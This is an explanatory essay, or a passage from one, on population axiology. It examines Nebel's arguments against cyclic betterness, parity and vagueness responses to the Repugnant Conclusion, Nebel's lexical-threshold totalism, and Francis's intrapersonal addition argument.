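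Trouble arises when we add suffering, as Nebel did with his good spectrum. Suppose we add the same 10^11 people, each with a welfare of −100, to every population. P1 then has an average and a total of zero, so it is neutral. P100 still has an average of about 1 and a total of about 10^110. Their averages differ by only about 1, so P100 is better than P1. No two averages in the new series differ by as much as 99, so every comparison depends on the totals and the cycle disappears.

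Muñoz's rule avoids the contradiction by accepting the original cycle and rejecting the mixed one, a kind of position Nebel finds not at all plausible. The rule does explain why the ranking changes, since the added people lower P1's average far more than P100's. But the excellent lives that made P1 seem better are still there, and it is hard to see why adding the same suffering to both populations should make P100 better than P1.

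Muñoz allows that a fuller theory might need more dimensions. A cyclist could score pleasure and pain separately and choose a rule that matches all her comparisons in the combined spectrum. But Nebel's proof starts from the comparisons, so it applies whether or not the scores behind them are fixed. The cyclist could add a separate rule about which scores count as good and which as bad, and that rule could classify A as bad and Z as good. But then some life in the series would be bad and the next one would be worse without being bad, a result Nebel found hard to believe in Temkin's example of the heads.

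## If "better than" is transitive, what becomes of the Repugnant Conclusion?

In his 2018 paper, Nebel mentions the mere addition paradox, Parfit's best-known argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, only in a note, as a case where transitivity might fail without a cycle. He doesn't argue about the conclusion itself. Let A be a population of excellent lives, and let A+ be the same people plus many others whose lives are worth living but much less good. Many people think A+ is neither better nor worse than A. They also think that A is better than Z, a population the size of A+ in which every life is mediocre, and that Z is better than A+ because it has more well-being and shares it equally. On these judgments, A is better than Z and Z is better than A+, but A isn't better than A+, so transitivity fails.

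These judgements violate transitivity but don't form a cycle, so Nebel's argument doesn't apply to them. It does apply to philosophers who avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by accepting a cycle of populations.

### A population version of the argument

Someone who thinks "better than" can run in a cycle can consistently call every population in the usual series good. To produce an inconsistency, we have to add the same misery to each population. The version below illustrates this, but Nebel does not give it.

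Population A contains ten billion people with excellent lives. Each later population has ten times as many people as the one before, with slightly worse lives, until Z has a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose every population also includes the same group of miserable people, just large enough to make A neutral overall. The cyclist's judgements still seem to apply. B has the same misery as A and ten times as many happy people, who are only slightly less happy, so B seems better than A. Each later population likewise seems better than the one before it, yet A still seems better than Z.

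D has ten trillion people whose lives are nearly as good as the excellent lives in A, and only enough misery to cancel out ten billion excellent lives. So D seems good. E is better than D, so by the goodness principle E is good too. The same reasoning applies to each later population, including Z. Since A seems better than Z, A must also be good. But we chose the miserable group so that A would be neutral.

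This argument assumes that adding the same people to two populations doesn't change which of them is better, a principle called separability. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) defends separability on the ground that we can choose between populations without knowing about people who are long dead or live on distant planets. A cyclist who gives weight to average welfare, as Muñoz's rule does, will reject separability. The argument also assumes that excellent lives can make up for miserable ones, though a reader who doubts this can imagine a milder kind of misery.

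If Nebel's argument succeeds, we can't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by accepting that "better than" can be cyclic. We must either accept the conclusion or deny that every step from A to Z is an improvement.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and say that we underestimate lives that are barely worth living. Perhaps the lives of affluent Westerners are barely worth living, in which case the lives in Z are not so drab. Nebel answers with a negative version of the conclusion: for any number of horrible lives, some number of lives just short of being worth living would be worse. If affluent Western lives are barely worth living, then lives just short of being worth living are only slightly worse than theirs. It is hard to believe that enough such lives would be worse than billions of lives spent entirely under torture.

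### Steps between populations that are on a par

Two things are on a par if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley compares ten people who each have twenty years of ecstasy with ten people who each have eighty years of comfort. Neither population seems better. If they were equally good, giving each of the comfortable people one more year would make their population better than the ecstatic one, which seems wrong.

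Parfit called this relation "imprecise equality" and used it to block the series. If B is only on a par with A, we can't infer that Z is better than A. But Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, report a proof by Toby Handfield that one such step isn't enough for someone who thinks A is better than Z. Suppose K and L are on a par, and all the other steps are improvements. Then K is better than A, A is better than Z, and Z is better than L. By transitivity, K is better than L, which contradicts the assumption that they are on a par. With two or more such steps, the contradiction disappears.

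This leaves the question of why every step looks like an improvement. Hájek and Rabinowicz answer it by defining value in terms of the preferences we may reasonably have. One population is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher, and almost better if nearly all do.

Suppose, for example, that each permissible ranking divides the populations at some point between A and Z. It places every population on A's side above every population on Z's side, and within each side it places larger populations above smaller ones. There are 25 possible dividing points, so there are 25 rankings. Each population after A comes above its predecessor in 24 of them, but A comes above Z in all 25. So A is better than Z, and each step towards Z is easy to mistake for an improvement because it falls only one ranking short of being one.

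Nebel thinks that appeals to parity fail once a series mixes good and bad. He strengthens his two principles so that they cover things that are on a par:

- If x is good, y isn't good, and we can compare them, then x is better than y.
- If x is bad, y isn't bad, and we can compare them, then x is worse than y.

In his combined spectrum, which runs from mild pleasure with agony to ecstasy with mild pain, A seems bad. Suppose B is worse than A or on a par with it. Then B must be bad too, because the second principle would make it better than A if it weren't. By the same reasoning, every later life is bad, including Z, which seems good. Similarly, in the population version, if D is good and no later population is worse than its predecessor, then Z must be good despite its misery.

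Nebel supports the strengthened principles by asking how a good artist could fail to be a better artist than one who isn't good. Something that isn't good but has a comparable kind of value is presumably neutral or bad, and a good thing should be better than either.

A believer in parity can resist this. Thornley describes a category of lives that are on a par with a neutral life, and so are neither good nor bad. A life of great joys and great sorrows might be one. A neutral life with one small pleasure added is good, because it is better than a neutral life, but it needn't be better than the life of joys and sorrows. This would be a counterexample to the first strengthened principle, so Nebel's case against parity is weaker than his case against cycles.

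Parity has another problem, which Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, call radical incommensurability. Thornley explains it with job contracts. At the same salary, a contract for forty hours a week is worse than one for a minute less. A raise might put the two contracts on a par, and a bigger raise would make the longer one better. But to block the Repugnant Conclusion, the series must include two kinds of life, one slightly worse than the other, such that no number of the worse lives would be better than even one of the better lives. Unlike in ordinary examples of parity, adding people can bring the larger population up to a par with the smaller one but can never make it better.

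Parity also seems not to help when lives differ only in length. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, imagines a series of populations in which everyone's life is as wonderful as the lives in A while it lasts, but lives are slightly shorter in each population than in the one before. In the last population, people live for perhaps one minute. Parfit's imprecision comes from differences in quality, which these lives don't have, so his view implies that enough one-minute lives would be better than A. Parfit thought this conclusion less repugnant than the original, but it isn't obviously acceptable.

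Nebel has since argued against parity more generally. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that for any adjective F, if x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. The condition excludes things like the square root of two, which isn't as tall as anything, even itself. So if two populations both have the relevant kind of value, either one is better or they are equally good, and they can't be on a par. Dorr and colleagues argue that we need this principle to explain why certain everyday inferences are valid, and that exceptions to it would have absurd consequences.

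The comparability principle that Dorr and colleagues defend also supports Nebel's strengthened principles. Suppose x is good and y isn't. Then y isn't at least as good as x, because if it were, y would be good too. By comparability, x is therefore at least as good as y, so x is better than y. But Dorr and colleagues assume that "better than" is transitive and set aside Rachels's and Temkin's arguments, so someone who thinks "better than" can be cyclic has no reason to accept their starting point.

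### Vague steps

Even if no two populations are on a par, it may be vague which of two is better. Nebel tentatively suggests that the spectrum arguments are versions of the sorites paradox, which seems to show that nobody can go bald because losing a single hair never makes someone bald.

He finds the same pattern in the twenty-five claims from his fallback argument, that each life in the combined spectrum is bad if the one before it is. Z isn't bad, so together the claims imply that A isn't bad either, though it contains a year of agony and only mild pleasure.

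Nebel thinks that words like "bad", which depend on several factors, often lead to this kind of reasoning. For example, a slight rise in blood sugar shouldn't make a healthy person unhealthy if her blood pressure also improves greatly. But after enough such trades, her blood sugar will be so high that she is unhealthy, however good her other results. He doesn't insist that this explains the spectrum arguments, and he leaves open the possibility that a long enough mild pain is worse than agony.

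Parfit, Rachels and Temkin all deny that a spectrum argument is a sorites. Parfit and Rachels point out that each step in a sorites seems to make no difference, whereas each step in a spectrum seems to make things better or worse. Temkin objects that a spectrum moves in the wrong direction for a sorites. In a sorites about tall people, they get shorter until they are no longer tall. But in a series of pleasures, each one seems better than the last, so it is odd to end with one that isn't better than the first.

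Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, answers with a spectrum argument that clearly does depend on vagueness. He says that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. The spectrum starts with a short ecstasy, and at each step the pleasure doubles in length but becomes slightly less intense. Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before, since it lasts twice as long and so slight a drop in intensity doesn't seem enough to end the ecstasy. But the last pleasure is barely noticeable and never ecstatic, so it doesn't outdo the first.

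"Outdoes" is transitive by definition, so at least one step must fail, namely the one where the pleasure stops being ecstatic. We can't say exactly which step that is because "ecstatic" is vague. Yet this series has both features that were supposed to distinguish a spectrum from a sorites, since each step seems to make a difference and each pleasure seems to outdo the last. So neither feature rules out vagueness as the explanation of a spectrum argument.

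Thomas also shows how his reply works on supervaluationism, a popular theory of vagueness. On this theory, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making our words precise. We can treat the 25 rankings from the earlier example as 25 ways of making "better than" precise. "B is better than A" is then true on 24 of them, "C is better than A" on 23, and so on down to "Z is better than A", which is true on none. The number falls gradually, even though each population seems better than the one before it. Each claim about neighbours is nearly true, which explains its appeal, but on every way of making "better than" precise, one of the 25 claims is false.

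This defence shows only that vagueness could explain our judgements about populations. Thomas leaves open whether it is the best explanation of any particular spectrum argument about value. As Thornley reports, Handfield and Rabinowicz object that there would still be some life that is better than any number of slightly worse ones, even if it is vague which life that is. Thomas can reply that we already accept something similar about "ecstatic", though where we draw the line matters much more for populations.

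### Nebel's lexical-threshold view

In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel uses a vague boundary to defend totalism, the view that one population is better than another if and only if it contains a greater sum of well-being. If we measure well-being with a single number, totalism implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough small positive numbers will add up to more than any large one. Nebel therefore measures it with two numbers, one for important goods and one for trivial goods. The important goods might include knowledge, virtue and friendship, and the trivial ones mild sensory pleasures.

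The simplest rule would compare populations by their important goods and use trivial goods only to break ties. But then one excellent life would be better than any number of mediocre lives, which Nebel finds too extreme. His lexical-threshold view adds a threshold for each kind of good. Let *i* be a population's total of important goods and *t* its total of trivial goods, and let Δ and δ be the two thresholds. X is at least as good as Y just in case one of these conditions holds:

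- *i*(X) − *i*(Y) is greater than Δ.
- *i*(X) is at least *i*(Y), and *t*(X) is at least *t*(Y).
- *i*(X) is at least *i*(Y), *t*(Y) is greater than *t*(X), and X's advantage in important goods divided by its disadvantage in trivial goods is greater than Δ/δ.

Suppose an excellent life has 10 units of important goods and no trivial ones, while a mediocre life has 1 unit of trivial goods and no important ones. Let Δ be 100 and δ be 1,000, so Δ/δ is 0.1.

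| Excellent lives | Mediocre lives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | The excellent life is better, since 10/50 = 0.2 |
| 1 | 200 | Neither is better, since 10/200 = 0.05 |
| 11 | Any number | The excellent lives are better, since 110 is greater than Δ |

No number of mediocre lives is better than one excellent life, so totalism no longer implies the Repugnant Conclusion. This result depends on what makes life worth living, so a hedonist who thinks no pleasure has this kind of priority over others can't use Nebel's method.

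In a series of lives running from excellent to mediocre, there must be a point where the lives no longer contain the important goods. Nebel thinks the location of this point is vague, because it can be vague whether someone can still appreciate beauty, form deep relationships or accomplish anything. He admits it sounds absurd that no number of lives just past this point could be better than one life just before it. But he thinks this is not much more absurd than saying that one life is excellent while a nearly identical one isn't.

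Thornley argues that lexical views face a dilemma. Either some good life is better than any number of lives that differ from it by perhaps one extra second of pain, or lexical views need the radical kind of parity described above. But he finds a parallel dilemma for views that accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so he thinks the problem gives us little reason to prefer those views.

Nebel's later work raises a more direct problem for the lexical-threshold view. The view needs populations that are neither better than one another nor equally good, and he says in a note that he now has serious doubts about whether this is possible. If it isn't, his view becomes the extreme one he wanted to avoid, on which a single excellent life is better than any number of mediocre lives.

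The lexical-threshold view also has surprising implications about risk. A slightly better mediocre life for certain seems better for a person than a mediocre life with a one-in-a-trillion chance of an excellent one. The view implies that the gamble is better, because no trivial good can outweigh even a tiny chance of important goods. Nebel says he finds the principle behind the first judgement very hard to reject.

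### A similar result without transitivity

Nebel uses that principle about risk as a premise in a newer argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*. He argues from claims about what is good for a single person whose existence is uncertain. He also assumes transitivity, but Francis (2023) reaches a similarly unwelcome result without it in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*.

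Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways things could turn out, and 999 separate groups of ten billion possible people. We can choose between two options, M1 and M2. These numbers illustrate Francis's general case.

| Option | Each of the first 999 cases | The last case |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | One group has excellent lives, a different group in each case | All 999 groups have mediocre lives |
| M2 | The same group has mediocre lives | All 999 groups have excellent lives |

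Each possible person would exist in exactly two of the 1,000 cases, the one assigned to her group and the last one. Under both M1 and M2, she would have an excellent life in one case and a mediocre life in the other. Her mediocre life would be slightly better in M2 than in M1, so M2 is better for her.

The same is true of everyone else. Francis then uses a principle he calls Weak Pareto for Equal Risk. It applies when everyone has the same chances and everyone who ends up existing is equally well off. Then, if one option is better for each person who might exist, it is better overall. So M2 is better than M1, although M1 offers a 99.9 per cent chance of ten billion excellent lives and M2 the same chance of ten billion mediocre ones. With more groups, we can bring that chance as close to certainty as we like.

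Francis thinks this is about as repugnant as the Repugnant Conclusion, since only the huge number of people in the last case could make M2 better. Some readers may find it easier to accept, because those people would have excellent lives. Giving up transitivity doesn't block the argument, which makes only one comparison between options. A cyclist who wants to avoid this result must also reject one of Francis's principles.

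The Pareto principle is the more vulnerable of the two. In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021), Petra Kosonen argues that it fails if we should ignore very small probabilities, because chances too small to matter to any one person can add up to a large chance that someone benefits. Francis also considers the idea that excellent lives have value beyond their value to the people who live them, so that what is better for everyone might not be better overall. He leans towards keeping the principle and accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, partly because anyone who rejects the principle must still answer the older arguments for that conclusion.
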